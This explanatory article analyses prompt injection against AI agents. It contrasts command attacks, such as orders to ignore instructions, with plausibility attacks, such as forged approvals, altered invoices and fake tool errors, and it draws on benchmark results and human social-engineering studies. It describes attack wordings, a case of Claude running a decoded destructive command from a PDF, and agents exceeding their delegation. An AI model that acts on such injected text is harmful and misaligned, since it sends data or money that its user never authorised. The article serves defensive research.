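# Command Attacks and Plausibility Attacks on AI Agents

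## How outsiders can steer an AI agent through what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by sending email or paying a bill. To do this work, it has to read text that other people wrote, including emails, web pages, invoices and shared documents. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may therefore be able to influence what it does next. Security researchers call text that exploits this prompt injection, and there are two broad kinds. In a command attack, the attacker openly tells the agent to drop its rules or its user's task. In a plausibility attack, the attacker describes a false situation in which the harmful act looks like part of the agent's job.

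A user asks an email assistant only to summarize the inbox, which contains two messages from an attacker who wants a certain file. In the first, the attacker orders the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the file. In the second, the attacker writes that the department has already approved an automatic acknowledgement, with the file attached, for messages of this kind, but doesn't order the assistant to do anything. In both cases, the attacker wants the assistant to email the same file to the same recipient, though the user never asked it to send any mail.

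### What the model receives

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which interleaves reasoning, action and observation. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes it, the conversation starts with a system message that sets out the agent's role and tools, followed by the user's task. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model generates its next step from the whole conversation so far, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or a stopping condition applies.

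The email assistant receives the attacker's message in its first observation, when the inbox tool returns the mail. The message is then part of the input to every later step, including any step where the model might call the tool that sends email.

Little in the format of that input separates the message from the user's request. Before each step, the software converts the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A chat template adds markers to show whether each part came from the developer, the user or a tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that these markers are the only separation, since the same attention mechanism processes the legitimate instructions and the body of a stranger's email. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December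 2025). He argued that a language model makes no distinction at all between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. He suggested treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges.

Developers train models to treat the markers as a ranking. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the order several vendors have published. The provider's system prompt outranks the developer's prompt, which outranks the user's message, and tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages carry no authority. Under this scheme, the agent can use an email's contents in its summary but must never follow instructions in the email.

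In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how firmly the ranking holds inside the model, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each kind of marker, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers and not style. Then they took text written the way users write and wrapped it in tool markers. In three of the models, the probes still gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text. The confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

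This result applies most directly to attacks that imitate the user. The email about an approved acknowledgement does not have to sound like the user to work. A model could correctly represent it as a message from a third party and still act on the false information in it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that makes a model act against the instructions of its user or its operator (whoever deploys the model). Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the set of data segments, such as emails, web pages and tool results. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text x into u, and indirect if x is in one of the segments of d. For an indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and only has to write something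 that the agent will later fetch.

The attack succeeds when the model's response meets the attacker's objective and violates either the rules in s or the original intent of u. Models generate text with some randomness, so the same x can work on one run and fail on the next. Under the formal definition, the attacker therefore searches for the x most likely to succeed, and constructs it so that the model treats it as an instruction of high authority. This describes the first email in the example very well, but the second less well, because a note about an existing approval reads as a statement of fact.

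Both emails are indirect injections, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt, typically by the user, to get a model to produce content that its safety training makes it refuse. People often confuse the two terms, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post complaining that they kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so some attacks are both. Making a translation tool output computer code is an injection, even if the code is harmless. If someone talks a bare model, with no system prompt, into giving forbidden advice, that is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there was no operator or user instruction to override.

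Sending a file is an ordinary task for the email assistant, and it would be the right thing to do if the user had asked. Training a model to refuse dangerous content gives little protection here, because the content is not dangerous. The only thing wrong with the act is that the user never authorised it.

### From typed overrides to planted text

The injections that first drew wide attention were commands. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated told it to ignore the directions above, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program joins its own database command and a visitor's form entry into one string, and the database runs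 a malicious entry as a command. Programs can prevent this by passing the entry separately, so that the database never executes it. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architectures of the time.

That same month, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to post nonsense and reveal its instructions. In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) sorted such attacks into goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts its hidden instructions. Perez and Ribeiro found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for either.

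All of these attackers typed straight into the system they were attacking. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) showed that this was unnecessary. From a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them. The paper also describes attacks by email, which let an attacker send text to a chosen victim without waiting for a search to retrieve it. A mail client that both reads and sends messages could pass an injection on to other people, like a computer worm. The attacker might not have to spell out each step, since a model given only a goal could fill in the details.

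Plain overrides have since become much less effective against frontier models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers could once simply edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting agents, but that models have become less vulnerable to this as they have improved. In an independent test, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. They ran 100 attacks per model. The agent complied 26% of the time with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and between 0% and 2% of the time with each of the others. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 tended to ignore override directives and continue the user's task.

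Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. An overall score does not show how attackers worded the attacks that still got through. OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and so are closer to the second email than to the first.

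### How a test works

Measuring these attacks requires an agent with real tasks, an attacker with a definite goal, and a reliable way to tell whether each succeeded. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that provides all three. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an evaluation of 13 models from six providers using that framework.

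AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and an online bank, each with working tools and invented data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The data contain placeholders where an outsider could realistically write, such as in the body of an email or on a web page. For each run, the framework puts the attack text into placeholders that the user's task will lead the agent to read.

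The agent then works as usual until it stops. One piece of code checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, mainly by comparing the state of the simulated accounts before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code instead of a language model to judge the results because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

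The framework pairs every user task in a setting with every injection task in that setting. The workspace setting, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. The first version had 629 pairs across the four settings.

The email assistant example fits this scheme. The user task is to write the summary, the injection task is to send the file, and the placeholder is the body of one incoming message. The security check looks for an outgoing email with the attachment, so a researcher can use it for both versions of the attack and change only the wording between them.

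Debenedetti and colleagues compared four ways of wording the same malicious tasks on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions worked in 5.4% of cases, and a bare to-do note worked in 3.7%. A message that posed as the user and asked for one more job before the original one worked in 57.7%. In a separate experiment, addressing the user or the model by the wrong name cut the success rate of this last message roughly in half. The percentages do not carry over to current models, but a tenfold difference from wording alone is a good reason to check what kind of wording a test uses.

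The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. The criteria for success can be strict. One travel task counted as a success only if the agent both booked the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailed out the user's personal information. It never succeeded on GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two.

Researchers report utility alongside the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate can mislead without these figures, because an agent that struggles to follow its user's instructions will often fail to follow an attacker's too. In the original results, for example, the model Command R+ had an attack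 success rate of about 1% but completed only 25% of the ordinary tasks.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

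Finally, tests can use static attacks, whose text is fixed in advance, or adaptive attacks, which the attacker rewrites in response to how the target behaves. Debenedetti and colleagues considered purely static tests unsatisfactory, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one text but fails against others.

Hofer and colleagues automated adaptive attacks. One model wrote candidate injections, a second scored the agent's reaction, and the search continued from the best candidates. Against GPT-5, these attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, and at least one attack succeeded on 30% of the task pairs over four independent runs. Injections optimised on smaller open models and reused unchanged on GPT-5 succeeded less than 1% of the time. Adapting may not explain the whole gap, because the reused injections came from a different search method that produced mostly garbled strings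 of tokens. Still, it is safer to treat the success rate of fixed attacks as a lower bound on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

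## What makes an attack a command and what makes it a plausible request

In a command attack, the attacker openly tells the agent to depart from its rules or task, as in the order to ignore instructions and send the file. A plausibility attack, such as the note about an approved acknowledgement, instead describes a false situation in which the harmful act seems permitted, expected or necessary.

Researchers have no settled names for these two kinds of attack. Hofer and colleagues call them coercive and exploitative. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts injections into off-topic and on-topic ones. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "near-target" for attacks whose intended result closely resembles a legitimate answer. These terms overlap but don't match exactly, and papers sometimes use the same term differently. In *Language Model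 Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service agents, "instruction manipulation" covers only explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy of how attackers construct injections, it refers to a class that includes every plain command.

### The truth test

An attack is a plausibility attack if, were every factual claim in the attacker's text true, the requested act would fall within the agent's delegation, meaning what the user has authorised it to do, whether stated or implied. If the act would still exceed that delegation, it is a command attack.

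An order to ignore previous instructions contains no factual claims, so nothing in it could, if true, make sending a file to a stranger part of the summary the user asked for. The approval note is different, because a real approval could make the acknowledgement part of the assistant's job, depending on who is entitled to widen the delegation. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant whose system prompt let it act if the user had authorised the act or the request matched verifiable organisational policy. Under such a prompt, a genuine departmental policy could be enough, but it would not be if the operator had limited the assistant to the user's explicit requests.

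Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian come closest to stating this test in print. They argue that many seemingly unrelated attacks all supply a false detail about the context that, "if true, would make the action appropriate". One of their examples is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval gives the agent no order, and all that matters is whether it is true.

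Another way to run the test is to ask whether an honest sender, whose claims were true, could have sent the same words and rightly expected the agent to act on them. Many honest emails read just like the refund email, because department heads do approve refunds. But no honest stranger could rightly expect the agent to drop the user's task, because a stranger isn't in a position to give that order.

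The result depends on the user's task as well as the attacker's text. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built this dependence into a dataset of 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause, which either asserts that the assistant has some authority to act or makes a neutral request. They ran each email under two user prompts, one that authorised only reading and one that authorised replies. Anyone who sees only the email cannot apply the truth test, because the user's delegation is in the prompt.

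Some attacks, such as a to-do note that lists an unrelated errand, contain neither an override nor a supporting story. Nothing in the note would make the errand part of what the user delegated, so the note counts as a command under the test, although its tone is much milder than an override's.

### Four differences that do not decide the matter

Both command attacks and plausibility attacks can be written as imperatives or as statements, so grammar doesn't distinguish them. Damianakis and Psounis list a technique in which the attacker describes the wanted behaviour as something that assistants do, with no policy, source or other claim attached. This is a command in the form of a statement, because even if assistants do behave that way, that doesn't give the agent permission to do so. Plausibility attacks can also be full of imperatives. For example, a forged invoice contains instructions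 for where to send the money, just as a real one does.

An attacker can deliver either a command or a plausible request by typing to the agent or by planting text for it to find. Damianakis and Psounis treat this difference as a matter of delivery and apply the same classes to both methods. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* covers only direct injection, in which the attacker is the customer in the chat. That customer could order the agent to ignore the refund policy or falsely claim that a supervisor had already approved the refund. A planted email could contain either message.

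Disguised text can also be either a command attack or a plausibility attack. Chang and colleagues separate visibility, whether the user can see the injected text, from interpretability, whether a person could understand it once visible. One of their examples is an encoded command attack, in which a web page displays an encoded order to give a fixed reply instead of the summary the user wanted. In a real case they describe, an attacker put malicious setup steps into a PDF that the user had asked Claude to follow. Claude rejected the destructive command in plain form but ran a version it first had to decode. The encoding hid what the command did, and the setup guide gave Claude a reason to run it.

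Emotional pressure is the easiest of these to mistake for plausibility, because people use both to manipulate each other. Telling an agent that it will let the team down if it refuses puts pressure on it without claiming that the action is permitted. An attack can also give a false context without any emotional pressure. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model repeatedly rewrite attack emails, the model sometimes mentioned the invented authorisation only as an incidental fact.

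### How the existing vocabularies line up

The published terms each capture part of the distinction. The table gives the closest equivalents.

| Vocabulary | Closest to a command attack | Closest to a plausibility attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Coercive strategy | Exploitative strategy |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Plain command or override | Pretext, consent claim, false premise or task embedding |
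| Chang and colleagues | Off-topic injection | On-topic injection |
| Gong and colleagues | Distant target | Near target |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | No separate term | False value for a parameter of the context |

Hofer and colleagues' distinction between coercive and exploitative strategies most closely matches the one between command and plausibility attacks. They drew it from successful injections found by their automated search, some against a small open model and others against GPT-5. Coercive strategies try to override the current task through apparent authority or structural tricks, such as a fake system alert or a line declaring that the previous context has ended. Exploitative strategies fit the injection into the current task. For example, when an agent had to read bills, one injection was a bill containing the attacker's account details.

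Hofer and colleagues categorize attacks by how they relate to the current task, which can give a different result from the truth test. Another of their exploitative examples is a false notice from a calendar plug-in that the calendar will stay locked until the agent deletes a certain file. They count this as exploitative because the deletion seems to enable the calendar entry that the user wanted. But even if the lock were real, permission to create an event might not include permission to delete a file that stands in the way, and many users would expect the agent to ask. If it doesn't include that permission, the agent would exceed its authority by following the notice, even when the notice's claims are true.

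PIAtlas fits this distinction less well because its six classes correspond to the parts of a text that an attacker can change while asking for the same act. Damianakis and Psounis name the classes instruction manipulation (the instruction itself), structural spoofing (its apparent source), obfuscation (its legibility), social engineering (the reason to comply), scenario framing (the situation) and output coercion (the form of the response). Instruction manipulation includes both plain overrides and malicious steps embedded in the user's task. Social engineering includes flattery and threats as well as false claims of approval or a business purpose, though only these claims could make an act legitimate if they were true. Scenario framing includes both requests to play an AI without rules and false claims that the agent is running in a harmless sandbox.

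This mismatch exists because Damianakis and Psounis designed their classes so that annotators could label short pieces of text without guessing the attacker's intent. That makes the labels easier to apply consistently, but no one can tell whether a supposed closing step belongs to a task without knowing the task. A researcher therefore has to check the user's request before converting PIAtlas labels into the categories of command and plausibility attacks.

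Chang and colleagues call an injection on-topic or off-topic depending on how the attacker's goal relates to the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice, an injection that replaces the summary with an advertisement is off-topic, and one that makes the agent report a lower total is on-topic. An attacker could pursue the lower total with a command attack, by ordering the agent to report it, or with a plausibility attack, by forging the total on the invoice.

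Gong and colleagues make a similar idea measurable. They use a reference outcome y_ref that completes the task correctly and a measure d of how much two outcomes differ. A target a is near if it is incorrect or harmful and d(a, y_ref) ≤ ε for some chosen limit ε. Suppose the user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. An announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. is a near target, and a reply containing only the word "HACKED" is a distant one. Because d compares outcomes and not the wording of the injection, an attacker can pursue a near target with a blunt order.

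Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have the opposite problem, because their account of false contexts also covers commands. They build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. They adapt its five parameters to agents: who originated the request, who receives the result, whose data or interests are at stake, what action or data is involved, and under what authority the agent would act. An attack supplies a false value for at least one of these. A forged approval supplies a false authority, which closely matches the definition of a plausibility attack. But they also count an order to ignore previous prompts as a false assertion of authority.

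Reading an override this way adds a claim that the attacker never made, namely that the attacker is entitled to cancel the agent's instructions. If that is allowed, a similar claim could be added to any order, and no attack would count as a command attack. The truth test should count only the claims that the attacker makes in the text.

### Hard cases

The format of a fake system notice implies a claim about who sent it. Suppose an attacker writes an email that imitates a message from the agent's operator and orders the agent to abort its current task. The operator outranks the user, so the agent should obey the notice if it were genuine. The email would therefore seem to count as a plausibility attack under the truth test.

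The position of the text prevents this. A genuine operator's message reaches the agent through the system channel, not in the body of a stranger's email, so no legitimate notice would appear where the fake one does. The test should assume the text's claims are true but leave the text where the agent found it. The fake notice is then a command attack formatted as an operator's message, which agrees with Hofer and colleagues, who count fake system alerts as coercive. A false error message returned by a tool can be a plausibility attack instead. Tools do return errors and suggest alternatives, so a forged error that points the agent to the attacker's address may resemble genuine ones.

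AgentDojo's standard attack message, in which the attacker poses as the user and asks the agent to do another job first, is harder to classify. A tag around the message presents it as a notice to the model. Damianakis and Psounis classify the tag as structural spoofing, the false identity as social engineering, and the extra step and the emphasis on its importance as instruction manipulation. If the user had written the message, the job would be authorised. But users normally give their agents tasks in the chat, not inside an incoming email or a web page, so genuine messages like this rarely appear where AgentDojo puts it. That makes it a command attack with a false identity, though not a pure one, since the attacker never asks the agent to abandon its task. Counts of the two kinds of attack in a dataset should report this template separately, because reclassifying it could change the result.

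Whether an attack is a command or a plausible request also depends on where it appears. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that some material, such as the skill files that teach an agent how to do a job, consists of instructions by design. A note addressed to the agent is normal there. The most common successful strategy in their automated attacks was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it. Genuine email threads also contain quoted replies, so this is a plausibility attack even though it depends on impersonation.

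An order justified by a false emergency can be either a command attack or a plausibility attack. If the attacker writes only that there is an emergency and the agent must send the notes at once, the order is a command attack with added pressure, because even a real emergency would not explain why this recipient should have them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe a more specific case, in which an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. They argue that if this were true, confirming would serve the user's interests and so be appropriate. The email is a plausibility attack because the claimed emergency is a reason to confirm the meeting. If the user had forbidden all replies, it would not be a plausibility attack, because a waiting client would not override that rule.

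An invoice with altered bank details and no instruction to the agent is the clearest plausibility attack. The user has asked the agent to pay the bill, and if the details were correct, paying into that account would be the task. Chang and colleagues have a category for attacks that leave the agent's sequence of actions intact and change only the content, and they note that an expected payment can still go to an unauthorised account. Some definitions of prompt injection do not easily cover this case. Gong and colleagues, for example, let their attacker add instructions to a document but not edit the existing text, which excludes an altered account number. Yet the agent would be acting against the user's wishes because of text that an attacker wrote.

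An approval claim can also be true. If the sender writes that the department head approved the refund, the department head did approve it, and that approval is enough under the agent's delegation, there is no attack. An agent that refuses has made a mistake, even if the sender looks suspicious. A true approval can still cause trouble when it covers only part of a message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested emails in which a colleague asked for an authorised internal action, such as creating a ticket, together with an unauthorised message to an outside contact. The outside message exceeded the delegation even if every claim in the email was true, so an agent that sent it had wrongly treated permission for the ticket as permission for the message. The truth test classifies attacks, so it doesn't cover cases like this, where an agent oversteps its delegation without being attacked.

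### Is the difference only one of degree?

One objection is that every attack asks for something, so the two kinds differ only in how much justification the attacker adds. Work by Damianakis and Psounis supports this view. They hold that every injection gives an instruction, and that even a bare request counts as instruction manipulation. They also write the same request in many forms, which shows how gradual the change from command to plausible request can be. An order to email the meeting notes can be recast as part of preparing the summary, then as a standard closing step, then as a record-keeping requirement.

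The altered invoice is an exception to the premise because it contains no request to the agent beyond those in an ordinary invoice. Damianakis and Psounis partly allow for this. Another taxonomy has a category for false data that changes a tool's input, and one of the labels they offer when translating it is a false premise alone, with no instruction manipulation.

A more general reply is that the objection merges two scales. Open conflict is how plainly the text opposes the agent's rules or task, and task fit is how closely the requested act resembles what the user wanted. If these were a single scale, more conflict would always mean less fit. But all four combinations are possible:

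| | Act fits the task poorly | Act fits the task well |
|---|---|---|
| **Open conflict** | An order to ignore the task and send a file | An order to ignore the printed total and report a lower one |
| **No open conflict** | A to-do note asking for an unrelated errand | An invoice with altered bank details |

It is less certain whether the scales affect agents separately. AgentDojo compared wordings on GPT-4o using the same malicious tasks, and the quiet to-do note did no better than the open override, so lower conflict alone was not enough to make an attack work. Gong and colleagues tested task fit by comparing near targets with a baseline of fixed targets on seven models, with up to three attempts on each sample. On language tasks, near targets that made the answer incorrect raised the success rate by between 9.3 and 35.8 percentage points. The rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7% for Meta-SecAlign-70B,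 which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

This suggests that fit matters, but it does not isolate the effect of fit, because a model wrote new instructions for each near target, so the wording changed too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected about 272,000 attempts in a public competition, but it does not isolate the effect either, because it deliberately used harmful acts related to what the agent was already doing. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The paper leaves comparing closely and distantly related acts to future work. A cleaner experiment would vary conflict and fit independently on the same user tasks.

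The two scales also don't replace the truth test. An attacker can invent a policy that would authorise an act far from the user's task, or give a bare order for an act close to it. In the series of requests about the meeting notes, the kind of attack changes when the attacker adds a claim that would authorise the sending if it were true. That claim can be more or less convincing. A clumsy forged invoice is still a plausibility attack, but it is less likely to succeed.

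The objection is strongest where the delegation is vague. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that users typically grant autonomy in casual, ambiguous language. If nobody has decided whether managing a calendar includes deleting a file that blocks it, the truth test gives no definite answer for the false plug-in notice.

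## What studies of pretexting and obedience show about people

People have long got keys, passwords and private records out of organisations by lying to staff. Security professionals call this pretexting, after the pretext, the invented role or story that makes a request seem normal. In a 2006 case, investigators working for Hewlett-Packard rang telephone companies, posed as journalists and Hewlett-Packard directors, and obtained those people's call records. A telephone company can properly give customers their own records, so the requests were wrong only because the callers lied about who they were. A plausibility attack on an AI agent likewise makes a request that would be proper if the attacker's story were true.

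Criminals also use pretexts on a large scale. Since 2008, callers claiming to work for Microsoft have told people at home that their computer has a virus, then sold them a fake repair. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) reports that 856 people complained about this scam to the Dutch Fraud Help Desk in 2014, and that 88 of them admitted paying. Nobody knows how many people hung up and never reported the call, so researchers have to make such calls themselves to measure how often the pretext works.

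### Staged attacks on university staff

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands staged attacks of this kind for several years, mostly on their own colleagues. Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff members, supposedly for a user survey, and asked them to chain the laptop to the desk, lock the door when they left and set a password. Students then tried to steal the laptops and succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, according to *Stealing for science* (2012), a university press release. Some found an unlocked door. Others posed as technicians, talked a cleaner or caretaker into letting them in, or claimed to have left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and to need it urgently.

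The release gives no separate rate for thefts that used a pretext, so the 50% also includes thefts that needed none. In *Laptop theft*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010) combined penetration tests with logs of real laptop thefts at two universities. They found that employees' awareness did most to stop thefts, while surveillance cameras and access control played only a limited role. If a thief poses as a technician and carries a laptop away, a camera can record it, but only someone who knows that no technician was due can recognise the theft.

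Tests like these deceive people at work. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warn in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that a badly run test can upset employees, invade their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. They designed two methods to reduce these effects and tried them out over two years. Because of the same concern, researchers can only stage attacks whose consequences they can undo, which limits what they can learn about people.

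In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 "offenders" visited the offices of 118 employees and followed a script that ended in a request for the office key. Among employees who had not been warned about such visits, 62.5% handed it over. Half of the offenders also used authority to persuade the employees, but this made no significant difference.

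*Physical location of smart key activators*, a related paper, describes a script in which the offender introduced a problem, offered a solution and then asked for the key. It gives a rate of 58.6% among 116 employees. This may not be an independent replication, because the two papers probably share many visits. If every visitor told a story of this kind, the experiment measured only what authority adds to a pretext.

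In the telephone study, four students rang 48 researchers at the university and told them their computers were sending out spam. The caller offered to fix the problem straight away if the target downloaded and ran a program from an untrusted website. Of the 26 people in the unwarned group, 12 did so. Every caller used the same script, so the result covers only one pretext, and the study had no comparison group that was told to run the program without a pretext.

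The University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) describes Bullée's experiment, in which 593 people received a phishing email that asked for personal information. The generic version persuaded 19.3% of its recipients, while a version with a personalised opening sentence persuaded 28.9%. This small addition to the pretext raised the success rate by about half.

People are poor at predicting whether they will comply with such requests. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands. None of them expected to install software for an unknown caller, and only 3% expected to hand a stranger their key. In the experiments, 40% of unwarned employees installed the software and 59% gave up the key. Reading about the request in a survey gives people a reason to suspect a trick, but an employee only hears a caller or visitor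 describe an ordinary-sounding problem.

Attackers seem to rely on authority more than the key experiment would justify. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018) splits 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers into single interactions between attacker and target, and checks each for six principles of persuasion. Authority appeared considerably more often than any other. *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (2020) analyses 86 real telephone attacks found in articles and videos. Authority was again among the most common principles, along with distraction and social proof (pointing to other people who have done the same thing).

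These counts show what attackers do but not how well it works, because the books describe successes and social engineers have little reason to publish failed calls. Authority is also hard to separate from the pretext, because a caller who claims to be from the IT department is also claiming a right to ask about passwords. *User Awareness Measurement Through Social Engineering* (2011) describes tests by a Turkish state research institute at six public agencies, in which the tester posed as a new IT employee and obtained passwords from between 50% and 100% of the people tested at each agency. The tester never asked for passwords without posing as an IT employee, so the tests can't show how much that role contributed.

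### How long a warning lasts

Before an experiment in which employees were asked to hand over their keys, the researchers gave a random group of them a leaflet about social engineering and an object meant to remind them of it. Of this group, 37.0% still handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the employees who had not been warned.

The telephone study tested how quickly the benefit faded. Some departments received a leaflet explaining how scammers operate and a card holder with an instruction to verify requests. Among people who had received these a week before the call, 1 of 11 installed the program. Among those who had received them two weeks before, 6 of 11 (55%) did, slightly more than the 46% in the unwarned group. Bullée and colleagues concluded that such campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term.

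The groups are too small to show when the effect disappears. If two more people in the one-week group had complied, its rate would have been 27% instead of 9%. The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't remember the material as unwarned, which partly undid the random assignment. But this does rule out the simplest explanation for the fading, that people forgot they were warned, because all six people who complied after two weeks remembered receiving the warning.

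Other results leave the size of the benefit uncertain. Bullée's thesis, with a larger sample of 92, gives telephone compliance rates of 40% without a warning and 17.2% with one. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) reached the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*. The telephone study also included no genuine calls from the IT department. Its warned employees may have become better at recognising a false story or just less willing to help any caller.

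### Orders and reasons in Milgram's experiments

The Twente studies compared pretexts that differed only slightly. For evidence about orders, psychologists usually turn to the experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants believed they were helping with research on learning and giving another volunteer electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The shocks were fake and the other volunteer was an accomplice. Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the maximum of 450 volts. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) recounts that 26 of 40 participants did so in the best-known condition.

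In Milgram's obedience studies, when a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, called prods, and only the last was plainly an order. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) examined how people responded to each prod in Burger's partial replication, which stopped at 150 volts. Their main finding, as Jarrett (2011) summarises it in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, was that the more a prod resembled an order, the less often it worked. Many textbooks nevertheless present Milgram's studies as proof that people obey orders.

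The table gives the share of participants who continued after each prod in Burger's replication. The middle column shows how 25 independent raters classified the prods, as reported in *Nothing by mere authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014).

| Prod | How raters saw it | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | A request | 64% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | An appeal to the needs of the research | 46% |
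| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | Partly an appeal to the research, partly an order | 10% |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | An order | 0% |

Milgram's own recordings show much the same thing. *Obedience without orders* (Gibson, 2019) reports that in two of the original conditions the experimenter used the fourth prod on 23 people. Only two of them gave any further shocks, and one of those two went on to 450 volts.

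The problem with these figures is that the experimenter always used the prods in the same order. Anyone who heard the fourth had already resisted the other three, and may have already decided to stop, no matter what the experimenter said next. *Shock Treatment* describes a restaging with 14 professional actors, almost all of whom refused at the fourth prod, but the restaging used Milgram's sequence, so it has the same problem.

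Haslam, Reicher and Birney gave each person only one kind of prod to continue. They asked 100 online volunteers to choose a negative word to describe each of 30 groups of people shown in photographs. The first photograph showed members of the Ku Klux Klan and the last a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more uncomfortable. After each choice, the volunteer saw the prod and could click to continue or stop. People who read that the experiment required them to continue went further than those told that they had no choice and those only asked to please continue.

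The researchers argue that people continue because they identify with the scientific project, a theory they call engaged followership. Their data more firmly support the narrower claim that giving a reason helped. All the significant differences between prods involved the appeal to the experiment. The order and the polite request did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear that politeness helped. The raters' classifications of the prods as justifications and as appeals to science were also perfectly correlated, so any other good reason might have worked just as well.

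Later evidence is mixed on whether people obey more when they think they are serving science. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) presents four studies using an online version of Milgram's task. In the first two, people completed more trials when they thought they were advancing neuroscience than when they thought they were advancing social science. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites another experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented it as a commercial marketing test.

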